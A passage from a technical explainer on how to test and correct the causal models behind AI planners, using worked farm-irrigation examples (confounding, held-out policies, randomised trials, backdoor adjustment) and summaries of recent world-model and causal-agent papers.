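Filling in the third column requires finding out how the actions were chosen. If a program chose them, the builder can read its code. If people chose them, the builder can ask what they looked at and why they sometimes departed from their routine. The builder is checking whether the model's inputs include everything that influenced both the actions and the outcome, which is one condition for logged data to be enough. People forget their reasons or never notice them, so their saying that nothing else influenced them is weak evidence.

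Extra data can sometimes expose a hidden cause. Suppose a neighbour has never watered, and heat harms the neighbour's crops as much as the farmer's. The farmer's water can't reach those crops, so without a hidden cause, their condition should be unrelated to the farmer's watering. Statisticians call their condition a negative control outcome. Regressing it on the farmer's watering gives a slope of −3/1.1, or about −2.73, instead of zero. The planner's estimate of −1.73 differs from the true effect of 1 by exactly this slope. A slope of zero wouldn't have ruled out a hidden cause that affected only the farmer's field.

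### Holding out a whole policy

Modellers usually test a model on a random sample of held-out records, but any confounding in the training records will also be in that sample. A better test is to train the model on records from one policy and test it on records from another that selected actions on a different basis.

Suppose another farm has the same soil and weather, but its sprinklers run on a random schedule with the same average and spread as the farmer's watering.

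| Test records | R² of the fitted line |
|---|---|
| Random weeks from the same farmer | 0.80 |
| Weeks from the farm with random sprinklers | −0.70 |

A negative R² means the line predicts worse than guessing the average every week. If there is no second farm, a change of staff or a retuned controller may split the existing records into two sets collected under different policies.

The test works only if the second policy breaks or changes the link between the action and the hidden cause. If the second farmer also watered more in hot weeks, the R² would be 0.80 again. A poor result doesn't prove confounding, because the second farm may have different soil, or its watering may fall outside the range where the model's curve is accurate. Old records from any number of policies can't show how people will respond to a policy that nobody has tried.

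### Comparing rankings

A planner chooses plans by how its model ranks them, so the builder should test that ranking directly. Suppose the builder tries five changes to the watering on the second farm, from one unit less to one unit more. The model ranks them in the reverse of their real order, although it explains 80% of the variation in the records. Testing five plans instead of three reduces the chance that a random ranking is correct from 1 in 6 to 1 in 120.

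A single score for how well a model ranks plans can hide the error that matters most. Suppose a model ranks 100 plans correctly, except that it puts the worst plan first. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, is still 0.94, but the planner chooses the worst plan. The builder should therefore also calculate regret, which is the difference in value between the best plan tested and the chosen plan. The test should include the plans the planner scores highest, because a search tends to select plans that the model overrates.

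A builder with a simulator can run each plan from the same saved state with the same random events, so that any difference in the results comes from the plans. The comparison can still be wrong if the simulator is inaccurate. Ranking a few plans correctly also doesn't rule out errors in ranking others, since under very general conditions an imperfect model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order.

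### A small randomised trial

In the last step, the builder randomly assigns cases, such as fields, patients or deliveries, to the current plan or the new one. Random assignment removes confounding, so the difference in average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the new plan's effect.

The number of cases a trial needs depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. Let d be that gain, measured in standard deviations of the outcome, and let n be the number of cases in each arm. The standard error of the difference between the arms is √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of exceeding that threshold, d has to be 0.84 standard errors above it.

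```
d  =  (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n  =  2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²
   =  2 × 7.84 / 0.04
   =  392 per arm                  for d = 0.2
```

| Gain to detect (standard deviations) | Cases per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 |
| 0.05 | 6,272 |

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of cases the trial needs. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the cases are fields, with 20 on each farm, each farm follows one plan, and outcomes on the same farm have a correlation of 0.05, the trial needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many cases, or about 764 per arm.

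A trial can often refute a bad model with fewer cases than it would need to show that the plan does harm. The planner on the second farm predicts that half a unit less water will improve the crops by 0.86, or 0.43 standard deviations. About 87 cases per arm are enough to detect a gain of that size. The real effect is a loss of 0.5, and the standard error in this trial is about 0.31. The prediction is therefore 4.4 standard errors from the real effect, and the trial will almost certainly refute it. But the loss is only 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the trial may well fail to show that the plan does harm.

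The builder should write down the predicted gain before the trial, because a plan can produce a gain even when the model behind it is badly wrong, and the planner will use the same model for its next plan. With 392 cases per arm, the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 standard deviations, so a measured gain of 0.2 contradicts a prediction of 0.5 but is compatible with one of 0.3. The optimiser's curse usually causes some shortfall even without confounding.

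A small trial can miss rare harm. If none of 392 cases under the new plan suffers a breakdown, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.8%. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only when everyone adopts the plan, as with the wind farms that slowed each other's wind. A short trial misses slow damage, such as salt building up in the soil. Some plans can't be tried on a random half of the cases. For example, a central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country.

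### Does accurate prediction make a model safe to plan with?

Five recent papers suggest that checking how accurately the model predicts, though quicker than these steps, isn't enough. Four are preprints with no stated peer review, and the fifth carries the header of a conference due in May 2027. Nearly all the experiments in the five papers were run in simulation.

*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) tests world models that take a camera image and an action and generate a video of what would happen next. The planner chooses the action whose video ends best. In one scene, a sharp and convincing video showed a robot arm reaching its target, but the arm missed in reality. A corrected model generated a video with a blurred, ghosted arm, but the planner using it chose the best action available.

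The tasks included kicking a simulated ball, moving a simulated robot arm and pushing blocks across a table. The block-pushing tasks used both simulation and real robot video. The training recordings mostly showed one default action. Other actions made up 25%, 5% or 0.5% of the recordings, which Kim and colleagues call high, partial and low support. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one averages 1.

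They also proposed a test, which they call a certificate. It compares the planner with each simple policy that always takes the same action.

```
margin  =  predicted gain over the fixed action  −  model error × coverage distance
```

Kim and colleagues estimate the model error from recordings kept out of training. The coverage distance is large if either policy relies on actions that are rare in the data. Suppose there are two actions, the planner always takes the rarer one, and the model error is 0.05.

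| Share of recordings with the rarer action | Coverage distance | Predicted gain needed for a positive margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| 0.5% | 14.2 | 0.71 |

In the simulated block-pushing task, the 22% of decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Kim and colleagues then selected the same share by video quality, using a standard measure of how closely the pixels match, and those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. Among the decisions of a single trained model, video quality was almost unrelated to regret (correlation −0.03). The certificate's margin was more strongly related (−0.40), with higher margins going with lower regret.

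They also used the certificate to decide when to collect recordings, reweight the data or run more simulations. They compared this method, CURE, with the unmodified world model and with other ways of planning from the same data, including copying the recorded behaviour, searching with a program that checks the result, and scoring actions pessimistically. The strongest competitor used ten world models and a pessimistic score.

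| Average regret over four tasks | Low support | Partial support | High support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified world model | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Ten models with a pessimistic score | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| CURE | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

The certificate doesn't test for hidden confounding, because Kim and colleagues assume that the data identify the effects of actions. The planner on the second farm would still pass when choosing between half a unit more and half a unit less water. Its estimated model error would be close to zero, and the margin in favor of less water would be about 1.73, although less water is really worse by 1.

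### Models that predict well without the right causes

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) uses a synthetic system to test whether a model correctly identifies which part of a system an action directly affects. An action pushes one of four objects arranged in a ring, and the push then spreads around the ring. Three other variables have no role in the physics but have a 0.95 correlation with the action in the training data. That correlation is reversed in the test data.

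The model with the lowest prediction error also had the lowest error about the effects of actions, but it used the action as a general input and had no part that represented which object the action pushed. A second model had to assign each action to a single variable, and in every test case it assigned the action to one of the three irrelevant variables. When Resani and Shi also trained it on which variable responded first, it identified the right object in 99.95% of cases, but its prediction error was still about 28% higher than the first model's.

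This comparison used one random seed, and it doesn't show that the most accurate model would plan badly. That model predicted smaller false effects on the irrelevant variables than the model that found the right object. A planner that needs only the final effect of a push might do well with that model.

A second experiment gives clearer evidence that a model can get causes wrong without a noticeable rise in prediction error. Resani and Shi made the observations less frequent, so that a push could pass through several objects between observations. The models' score for identifying direct links between objects fell from 0.999 to 0.337, where 1 is perfect, while prediction error hardly changed. Two observations far apart in time can't show whether A pushed B and B pushed C, or A pushed both. In a separate study, Resani and Shi added their training method to an existing planner, and its success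 rate changed by no more than three percentage points.

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tries to measure directly whether a model separates actions with different consequences. In one task, a robot pushes an object that may be hidden behind a screen, and two pushes can produce nearly identical images even though only one moves the object. The measure, counterfactual separability, uses pairs of action sequences that start from the same situation. It is the probability that a pair with different outcomes lies further apart in the model's internal representation than a pair with the same outcome. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

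| Type of model | Separability, hidden object | Success | Separability, maze | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reconstruct images | 0.61 | 47.8% | 0.58 | 52.4% |
| The same, with rewards | 0.66 | 55.6% | 0.63 | 58.1% |
| Contrastive prediction | 0.70 | 58.4% | 0.68 | 61.5% |
| Dreamer-style | 0.69 | 62.9% | 0.67 | 65.7% |
| TD-MPC-style | 0.71 | 65.1% | 0.70 | 67.3% |

The correlation between separability and success is 0.94 for the hidden object and 0.95 for the maze, but both correlations come from the same five types of model. Assuming normal distributions, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.94 with five points runs from about 0.34 to almost 1. In both tasks, the contrastive model also ranks just above the Dreamer-style one on separability, even though the Dreamer-style one succeeded more often.

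Zhou and Zhang's own model scored higher on both separability and success. They don't count this as independent evidence, because they trained the model to separate outcomes. They also give no matching correlation for prediction error, so the study can't show that separability is the better guide. Measuring separability requires the true outcome of each action sequence, which the simulator supplied. Outside a simulator, someone would have to carry out the sequences to collect those outcomes.

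### When causal structure helps a forward model

Two of the papers examine when it helps to build causal structure into a forward model, which predicts the results of an agent's actions. Madapathi generated random systems of 10 or 20 variables and gave each planner a choice of actions, some of which would later push a safety variable over a limit. One type of model had a separate equation for each observed variable and learned which variables affected it. Three others had no such structure.

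The structured model predicted three steps ahead more accurately than its competitors in all 396 comparisons. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner with the true equations and 1 matches a planner that assumes actions do nothing. In systems of 10 variables, the structured model scored 0.25 and the best competitor 0.31, a difference small enough to be noise. When actions set two variables at once, which never happened in training, the structured model scored 0.18 and the best competitor 0.28. Structure therefore helped more with new combinations of actions than with familiar ones.

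The same structure did worse than no structure when the model had to learn its own internal variables. The violation score rose to 0.68, although the error in predicting the next observation rose only from 0.030 to 0.033. Much of that error was measurement noise, which hid the difference between the models. The difference was clear when they predicted three steps ahead after a random intervention, with errors of 0.009 and 0.032. A builder who has only one accuracy figure should therefore check whether it comes from predicting the next recorded observation or several steps after an intervention.

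A useful test of a planner's causal model includes actions that affect the goal variable through other variables. An earlier version of Madapathi's paper reported that causal structure made a planner 36 times safer, a claim he has since withdrawn. The model had learned a causal diagram with no arrows. It passed because each test action set the safety or goal variable directly, so a model only had to predict that setting a variable changes it. The competing model failed mostly because the test used values outside its training range. With values inside that range, its violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%.

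Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, studied language-model agents that work with several connected services, such as payment and delivery. They first varied the strength of a hidden confounder in a synthetic system. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the squared error of a purely observational model under intervention grew from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed near 0.04. This result confirms their theory in a system built to match it.

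The results on simulated household and customer-service tasks were less tidy.

| Share of tasks completed | Household | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Observational model | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| True causal structure | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
| Song and Cai's full method | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

In the airline tasks, agents with the true causal structure did worse than agents with an observational model. On one set of customer-service tasks, highlighting the current goal raised success with the true structure from 45% to 75%, so an agent can have the right causal structure and fail to use it. The full method also checked each action's prerequisites and compared the result with the prediction, so its advantage can't all come from causal knowledge.

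Song and Cai say that the agent results reported without confidence intervals are diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. If each household figure came from one independent pass through the 134 tasks, the standard error of the difference between two figures would be about 6 percentage points, and the full method's lead over the observational model would be about two standard errors.

### Does competence settle the matter?

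Some people would skip all these tests for a planner that already performs well, because they think a system can't succeed in many different conditions without knowing what causes what. Two theorems make part of this argument precise.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision after seeing some of the variables in its environment. Its score depends on the decision and the state of the environment. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable's value or adding a constant to it, and the agent knows what changed. If the agent decides optimally after every such change to any variable, and after every random mixture of changes, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the complete causal diagram and the probabilities of all variables that influence its score.

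For example, suppose a gardener decides each evening whether to cover some seedlings, and scores 1 for covering them on a frosty night or leaving them uncovered on a frost-free one, and 0 otherwise. Frost is more likely under a clear sky. Someone then announces a lottery that clears the sky with probability p and otherwise prevents frost. An optimal gardener starts covering the seedlings when the chance of frost reaches one half, so the value of p at which the decision changes reveals how often a clear sky brings frost. A second lottery, which brings clouds with probability p and otherwise causes frost, reveals how often frost occurs under clouds.

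```
first lottery      p × P(frost | do(clear)) = 0.5
                   changes at p = 0.625     →  P(frost | do(clear))  = 0.8

second lottery     p × P(frost | do(cloudy)) + (1 − p) = 0.5
                   changes at p ≈ 0.556     →  P(frost | do(cloudy)) ≈ 0.1
```

The probability of frost differs between the two settings of the sky, so the sky affects the frost. If the frost affected the sky instead, and nothing else linked them, the probability of frost would be the same under both settings.

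Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider an agent whose average score falls short of the best possible by a bounded amount. Its decisions determine an approximate causal model, which may omit weak causal links. While the shortfall is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the parts of the environment that affect its score. That is true of covering seedlings, which doesn't change the frost. But the theorem doesn't apply to a planner that changes the soil by watering a field, or to most of the other planners discussed here. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, gives a version for decisions that do influence the environment.

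The second theorem does cover actions that change the environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n smaller ones, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out the probability P of each transition, meaning each possible next state after an action, with an error of at most

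```
√( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )
```

The method gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Its choice shows which goal it is better able to achieve, and many such choices narrow down the transition probabilities. With n = 51 and a perfect agent, the estimate for a transition with probability 0.5 is off by at most 0.1. An agent that is good only at reaching a goal in the next step need not have learned these probabilities at all.

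Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The agents learned from randomly chosen actions, so the experiment didn't include the confounding that affects many real records.

This theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and in which every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, including variables such as rain or heat. Judging by its title, a follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), covers environments that the agent sees only in part. Even under the original assumptions, when two variables change in the same step, the recovered model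 may not show which caused the other.

Neither theorem guarantees that a particular planner's causal model is right about a new action. Both assume an agent that succeeds across a very wide range of changes or goals, and the builder doesn't yet know whether the planner does. A good record under the current policy doesn't establish this, as the self-confirming equilibrium in inflation policy showed. The second theorem also covers only actions with which the agent has already shown its competence, and nobody has checked whether it achieves goals that depend on a new action.

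A model within the error limits can also lead to serious mistakes. For a transition with a probability of 1%, the limit at n = 51 is about 2 percentage points, so the agent's choices are compatible with a model in which the transition never happens. If the water pump described earlier had a 1% chance of breaking each day, a planner that missed this risk would overestimate the pump's value by a factor of two over an effective horizon of 100 days.

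The first theorem suggests an easy extra check: tell the planner about a change and see whether its predictions respond correctly. The builder of the rain-gauge planner could add a note to the model's input that someone has just filled the gauge with a hose. If the model still predicts healthy crops, or can't take the note as input, it isn't ready to be used for deciding whether to fill the gauge. A correct prediction would show only that the model can handle that particular change.

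## How to correct the causal model

A test can show that a planner's model is wrong about an action's effects without showing what those effects are. To correct the model, a builder needs new information, and the ways of getting it differ in the resources they require and the errors they remove.

| Method | Main cost | What has to be true | Error it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise some actions | Some worse choices, and waiting for results | The actions are safe to vary, and their effects appear during the trial | Confounding and reversed arrows |
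| Adjust for recorded causes | Measuring the causes | The records include every common cause, and each action occurs in each kind of situation | Confounding by those causes |
| Record the agent's own decision | One more variable to model | The builder controls the program that chose the actions | Confounding by what the program saw |
| Retrain on the planner's failures | The failures | The planner takes the actions the model is wrong about | Errors that make bad plans look good |
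| Ask people to compare predictions | Many comparisons | People can see which prediction is wrong | Obvious physical errors |
| Infer the causal diagram from data | Computation and strong assumptions | Usually, no hidden common causes | Reversed and missing arrows |

### Randomising some actions

On the second farm, where the farmer watered more in hot weeks, the builder could toss a coin each week. On heads the farmer adds half a unit to the usual amount of water, and on tails takes half a unit away. The coin toss doesn't depend on the heat, so the average difference between heads weeks and tails weeks is the effect of one unit of water. This works like the test signal engineers add to a controller's output. After 20 weeks the standard error is about 0.9, which is probably enough to discredit the model's estimate of −1.73 but not to show that watering helps.

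An experiment usually costs something, because the planner has to take actions that its model rates as worse. Suppose the usual irrigation schedule earns 1 per season. A new schedule earns either 2 per season, with probability 0.3, or nothing, and one season is enough to find out which. Over T seasons the expected totals are

```
keep the usual schedule                T
try the new one, then keep the better  0.6 + 1.3 × (T − 1)
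```

The new schedule earns 0.6 on average in its first season. After that, the farmer earns 2 per season if it worked and 1 if it didn't, which averages 1.3. Trying it raises expected earnings if at least three seasons are left, and over ten seasons it earns an average of 12.3 instead of 10. A planner that maximises only the current season's expected result will never try it.

Control engineers call this problem dual control. The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term around 1960 for controllers whose actions both steer a system and reveal how it works. The best action depends on what the planner would know after each possible result and what it would then do. With many actions and noisy results, there are too many possibilities to calculate exactly, so engineers use approximations, such as adding a little random variation to the action that looks best.

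A planner that acts cautiously without accounting for what it could learn can remain uncertain. Suppose it wants to improve the crops by 1 unit and estimates that each unit of water adds 1, with a variance of P. To minimise the expected squared error, it should apply 1/(1 + P) units. It therefore applies less water when it is more uncertain, and it learns less as a result, because the information it gains about the effect of water grows with the square of the amount it applies.

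| Variance of the belief (P) | Water applied | Information gained, compared with a full unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4% |

The planner that knows least about watering also learns least from each attempt.

A similar problem affects robots that learn from an expert's demonstrations and practise inside a world model. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that a cautious policy avoids situations where the model is uncertain. If the same policy collects the new data, those situations stay unexplored, and the robot hasn't learned what to do when a disturbance pushes it into one. They therefore trained a second policy, the explorer, to collect data. It seeks situations where the model is uncertain but predicts that the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. In a full 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps,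 in short bursts, and the main policy acts for the rest. After training, the robot uses only the main policy.

The comparison method, CMIL, used the same cautious objective but had no explorer. In a simulated maze, success rose from 41% with CMIL to 100% with the explorer. In a task where a robot arm closes a tap, it rose from 30% to 70%, and from 5% to 85% when the robot's actions took effect late. Some results were worse with the explorer, including success at pressing a handle, which fell from 75% to 70%. Each figure is an average over only three training runs. When Chen and colleagues removed the requirement that the main policy be able to recover, the explorer's later results got worse, most clearly in the maze and in a running task.

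This kind of exploration corrects errors caused by too little data, but it may never uncover confounding. The explorer measures uncertainty by how much several models trained on the same records disagree. On the second farm, with enough records, all the models would agree on a slope of −1.73, so nothing would prompt the explorer to test it. A builder should therefore also randomise actions when the records don't make clear why they were taken, even if the models agree on their effects.

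### When a planner can't experiment

The calculation for the new irrigation schedule assumed that a bad season does no lasting harm. Suppose instead that the bad version permanently ruins the soil. Trying the schedule then earns 0.6 per season on average, however many seasons remain, so the planner should keep the usual schedule. Actions such as releasing a new species or draining a wetland can have similarly irreversible effects.

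Experiments are also harder to justify when effects are slow to appear. If the farmer has to use the new schedule for five seasons before its value becomes clear, the expected total over ten seasons is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1.3 = 9.5, which is less than the 10 from keeping the old schedule. The experiment increases the expected total only if at least 12 seasons remain, and by then the climate or the crop may have changed.

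Effects that appear only on a large scale, such as a falling water table, are even harder to test. Small trials miss them, and a trial on every farm leaves no farms for comparison. For self-driving cars, the most useful data would come from near-accidents, which nobody should deliberately cause on a public road. In such cases a builder can sometimes use a simulator or an accidental change in policy, but usually has to learn more from the existing records.

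### Adjusting for what drove the action

If the records include the common cause, a builder can remove its influence by calculation. Suppose the farmer has recorded for 200 weeks whether each week was hot, whether watering was heavy or light, and whether the crops were healthy.

| | Heavy watering | Healthy | Light watering | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot weeks | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
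| Mild weeks | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| All weeks | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

Across all weeks, crops were less healthy in heavily watered weeks than in lightly watered ones. But among hot weeks alone, and among mild weeks alone, crops were healthier with heavy watering. The overall comparison is misleading because 80% of the heavily watered weeks were hot, compared with 20% of the lightly watered ones.

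In the causal diagram, heat has an arrow to watering and another to the crops. A route from action to outcome that begins with an arrow into the action is called a backdoor path. If a variable z blocks every such path, the backdoor formula gives the effect of the action:

```
P(y | do(x))  =  Σ  P(y | x, z) × P(z)
```

The sum runs over the values of z. Half of all weeks were hot, so each kind of week gets a weight of 0.5, no matter how much water the farmer chose.

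```
P(healthy | do(heavy))  =  0.50 × 0.5  +  0.90 × 0.5  =  0.70
P(healthy | do(light))  =  0.30 × 0.5  +  0.80 × 0.5  =  0.55
```

Heavy watering therefore raises the chance of healthy crops by 15 percentage points, although it appears to lower the chance by 12 in the totals. The standard error is about 7 points, mostly because there were only 20 hot weeks with light watering. If there had been none, the formula would have had no value to use for that combination.

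The same table can evaluate a rule that depends on the weather. The farmer's own habits kept the crops healthy in 64% of weeks. Watering heavily in hot weeks and lightly in mild ones would give 65%, and watering heavily every week would give 70%.

Adjusting for the wrong variable can introduce an error. If water helps the crops only by moistening the soil, comparing weeks with equally moist soil will show no benefit from watering, because the adjustment removes the effect. A builder should adjust for causes of the action and leave out its consequences.

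A poor measurement of the right variable may not be enough either. In the earlier model of the second farm, Y = X − 3U, a regression on watering and an exact temperature gives the true slope of 1. Suppose the thermometer has a random error whose variance is a tenth of the variance in heat. The slope is then −0.43, which still has the wrong sign, because the farmer's watering follows the heat so closely that it helps predict the heat that the thermometer misses. The sign is correct only when the error variance is below about 5% of the variance in heat.

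The frontdoor formula works in some cases where nobody measured the common cause. It requires a variable that carries the action's whole effect and that the hidden cause influences only through the action. The formula would fail with soil moisture on this farm, because heat also dries the soil directly.

### Recording the agent's own decision

If a program chose the actions, its builder can record any step between its observations and its actions. Rezende and colleagues corrected partial models, which leave out some of the agent's observations, by recording a variable z that lies between the agent's internal state and its action. The agent's observations can influence the action only through z, so z blocks the backdoor path.

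The variable z can be the agent's full internal state, the probabilities its policy gives to each action, or its intended action. The full state is the most informative, but a model has to predict z in order to plan, and predicting the full state takes a lot of computation. The action probabilities are smaller, and the intended action is simpler still. To use the intended action, the program records the agent's decision, then occasionally substitutes a random action.

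The resulting causal partial model makes two kinds of prediction. It predicts what the agent will intend at each step, and it predicts the outcome from both the intention and the action carried out. In the FuzzyBear game, where a hidden bear misled the planner, an agent that is right about 90% of bears gives these figures:

```
intends to hug (half of visits)   value of hugging  =  0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5)  =   0.85
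intends to run (half of visits)   value of hugging  =  0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5)  =  −0.35

average value of hugging                                                       =   0.25
```

The average is the correct effect of hugging. Under the model, hugging only when the agent intends to would earn 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425, which is less than the 0.6 for staying at home, so the planner stays at home. The intention gives the planner information about the bear even if the model doesn't represent bears. If the old agent was usually wrong, the planner can do well by doing the opposite of what that agent intended.

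The random substitutions are necessary because the model needs data on what happens when the agent hugs a bear it meant to run from. In the search experiments, the agent chose at random 1% of the time. At that rate, 10,000 visits to the forest would include only about 25 such hugs, so learning about rare combinations may take a lot of data.

In the version of Pac-Man described earlier, the causal model used the intended action as z. All the models learned from games played by one fixed policy. Planning with the causal model and a search like MuZero's produced a much better policy than that fixed policy. The published results are curves from at least eight runs, without exact scores in the text.

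In the three-dimensional maze, z was the set of action probabilities. The causal model made the correct predictions described earlier, with food in about half of the runs, when it generated these probabilities itself. When the researchers instead supplied the probabilities from a real run and the actions were consistent with them, the model predicted food every time, because the probabilities depended on where the agent had seen the food.

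The method protects a model only against changes in the agent's policy. Rezende and colleagues leave changes in the environment to future work. The method also limits the planner to testing policies that depend only on the starting state, past actions and recorded values of z. Testing a policy that reacts to anything else requires new data and retraining.

People can sometimes supply a similar record. The farmer could write down the intended amount of water each week before tossing the coin. Among weeks with the same intention, the coin still determines how much water the field gets, so a regression on the intended and actual amounts gives the true slope of 1. The written intention accounts for most of the effect of the heat and reduces the unexplained variance from 4.1 to about 0.8, so the trial needs a fifth as many weeks for the same precision.

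### Retraining on the planner's own failures

Another approach is to let the planner act, add the results to the training data and retrain the model. Sommer and Schilling tried this with RP1, the planner whose world model wrongly predicted that missed grasps would pick up a cube. In each round, they ran the trained planners for 3,600 episodes and mixed the results equally with the original demonstrations. Then they retrained the world model, followed by the planner.

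Each result is reported as a success rate and as a "hard" score. An arm that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the tasks with a goal 25 steps away, so the hard score measures how much of the remaining 44 percentage points the planner gains. Despite its name, it comes from the same tasks as the success rate.

| World model | Success before | Success after | Hard score before | Hard score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
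| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

Failures fell by about a third with LeWorldModel and by more than half with the second model. Sommer and Schilling kept whichever round did better on separate validation tasks. That was the first round for LeWorldModel, whose second round was slightly worse, and the second round for the other model. With 150 test episodes per trained planner, the standard error is about 2 percentage points at this level of success, so the smaller improvement could be partly chance.

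Retraining worked here because the model overrated a bad grasp, the planner tried it, and the camera recorded the miss. Retraining does not always remove confounding. Suppose the planner on the second farm takes half a unit off the farmer's usual amount every week. As before, the crops get worse by 0.5 instead of improving. The builder pools equal numbers of old and new weeks and refits the line.

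```
old slope                                   −1.9 / 1.1                      ≈  −1.73
slope after retraining on the pooled data   (−1.9 + 0.0625) / (1.1 + 0.0625)  ≈  −1.58
```

The model still recommends less water because watering rises and falls with the heat within each period, and this variation outweighs the difference between the periods. The builder would do better to compare the averages for the two periods. Watering fell by 0.5 and the crops got worse by 0.5, which gives the correct slope of 1 if the weather was similar in both periods. The records therefore need a column for the policy that chose each action.

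Retraining also can't correct errors about actions the planner avoids. Suppose doctors gave a useful drug mainly to their sickest patients. The records make the drug look harmful, so the planner never prescribes it and gets no new data on it. Errors about actions the model overrates tend to be exposed, because the planner takes those actions and they fail. But the actions it underrates stay out of the data, as low inflation did in Sargent's self-confirming equilibrium. To correct those errors, someone has to try the avoided actions deliberately or find records from a policy that used them.

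### Asking people which prediction is wrong

People can often see that a prediction is impossible even if they couldn't demonstrate the right action. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses such judgements to repair a world model without collecting more data from the environment. A judge compares two imagined events and chooses the more realistic one. The question has to be about realism, because a judge asked which maze run is better might choose the one that reaches the exit by passing through a wall.

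The model treats its own probabilities as a forecast of the judge's choice. In the simplest case, each event is a single step:

```
P(judge prefers event A)  =  P(A in the model) / (P(A in the model) + P(B in the model))
```

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.02 to stopping at a wall and 0.08 to passing through it. It forecasts a 20% chance that the judge will prefer stopping. If the judge prefers stopping, training raises the probability of stopping relative to that of passing through. RENEW chooses most of its questions from situations where several versions of the model make different predictions.

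The researchers trained models of simulated mazes on a small set of recorded moves and then gave them 1,600 comparisons.

| Correctly predicted moves | 5 × 5 maze | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Questions from random situations | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| RENEW | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

In a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the model, while questions from random situations made it worse. However, each comparison carries little information. Models trained from scratch on comparisons needed around a million of them to match models trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

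In these experiments, a program made the comparisons instead of people. It had access to the true result of every move and made no mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured how well the repaired models predicted, but didn't test whether planners using them made better decisions.

RENEW targets coarse errors, such as an object passing through a wall or a cube attaching itself to a gripper that missed. A person would also know that filling a rain gauge doesn't water a field, but RENEW might not send that prediction to a person, because every version of the model could make the same mistake with equal confidence. A judge who sees only one week's water and crops on the second farm can't tell which prediction about watering is wrong. People can also share the model's error, as the officials behind the sparrow campaign did.

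### Is causal structure too hard to infer?

Manheim doubts that better methods will solve the problem. He thinks inferring causal structure is computationally hard, and that even randomised trials can't reveal it well unless they test every combination of the variables (the full factorial set). Ten on/off actions have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million.

Finding the best causal diagram can take a lot of computation. With 3 variables there are 25 possible diagrams without loops, with 5 there are 29,281, and with 10 there are about 4 × 10¹⁸. David Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek proved in 2004 that finding the best one is NP-hard even with unlimited data, so no known method is fast in every case. But Tom Claassen, Joris Mooij and Tom Heskes showed in 2013 that if each variable has only a few direct links, the number of statistical tests needed grows as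 a power of the number of variables, even with hidden common causes. That power can still be large, so the calculation may be slow.

The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* cites a 2022 result by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues that observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. Faster computers can't remove this limit. However, *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* argues that correlations among three or more variables can sometimes show which way causes run. The two claims are compatible, because extra variables rule out some diagrams, as with the sprinkler, the rain and the slippery pavement, but only under assumptions about what the records leave out.

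Experiments reduce the difficulty much more than Manheim's claim suggests. In 2005 Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that log₂(N) + 1 experiments are enough to find all the causal relations among N variables, if each experiment can randomise any number of them at once. For 16 variables that is 5 experiments, and for 1,024 it is 11. With four variables, the plan looks like this:

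```
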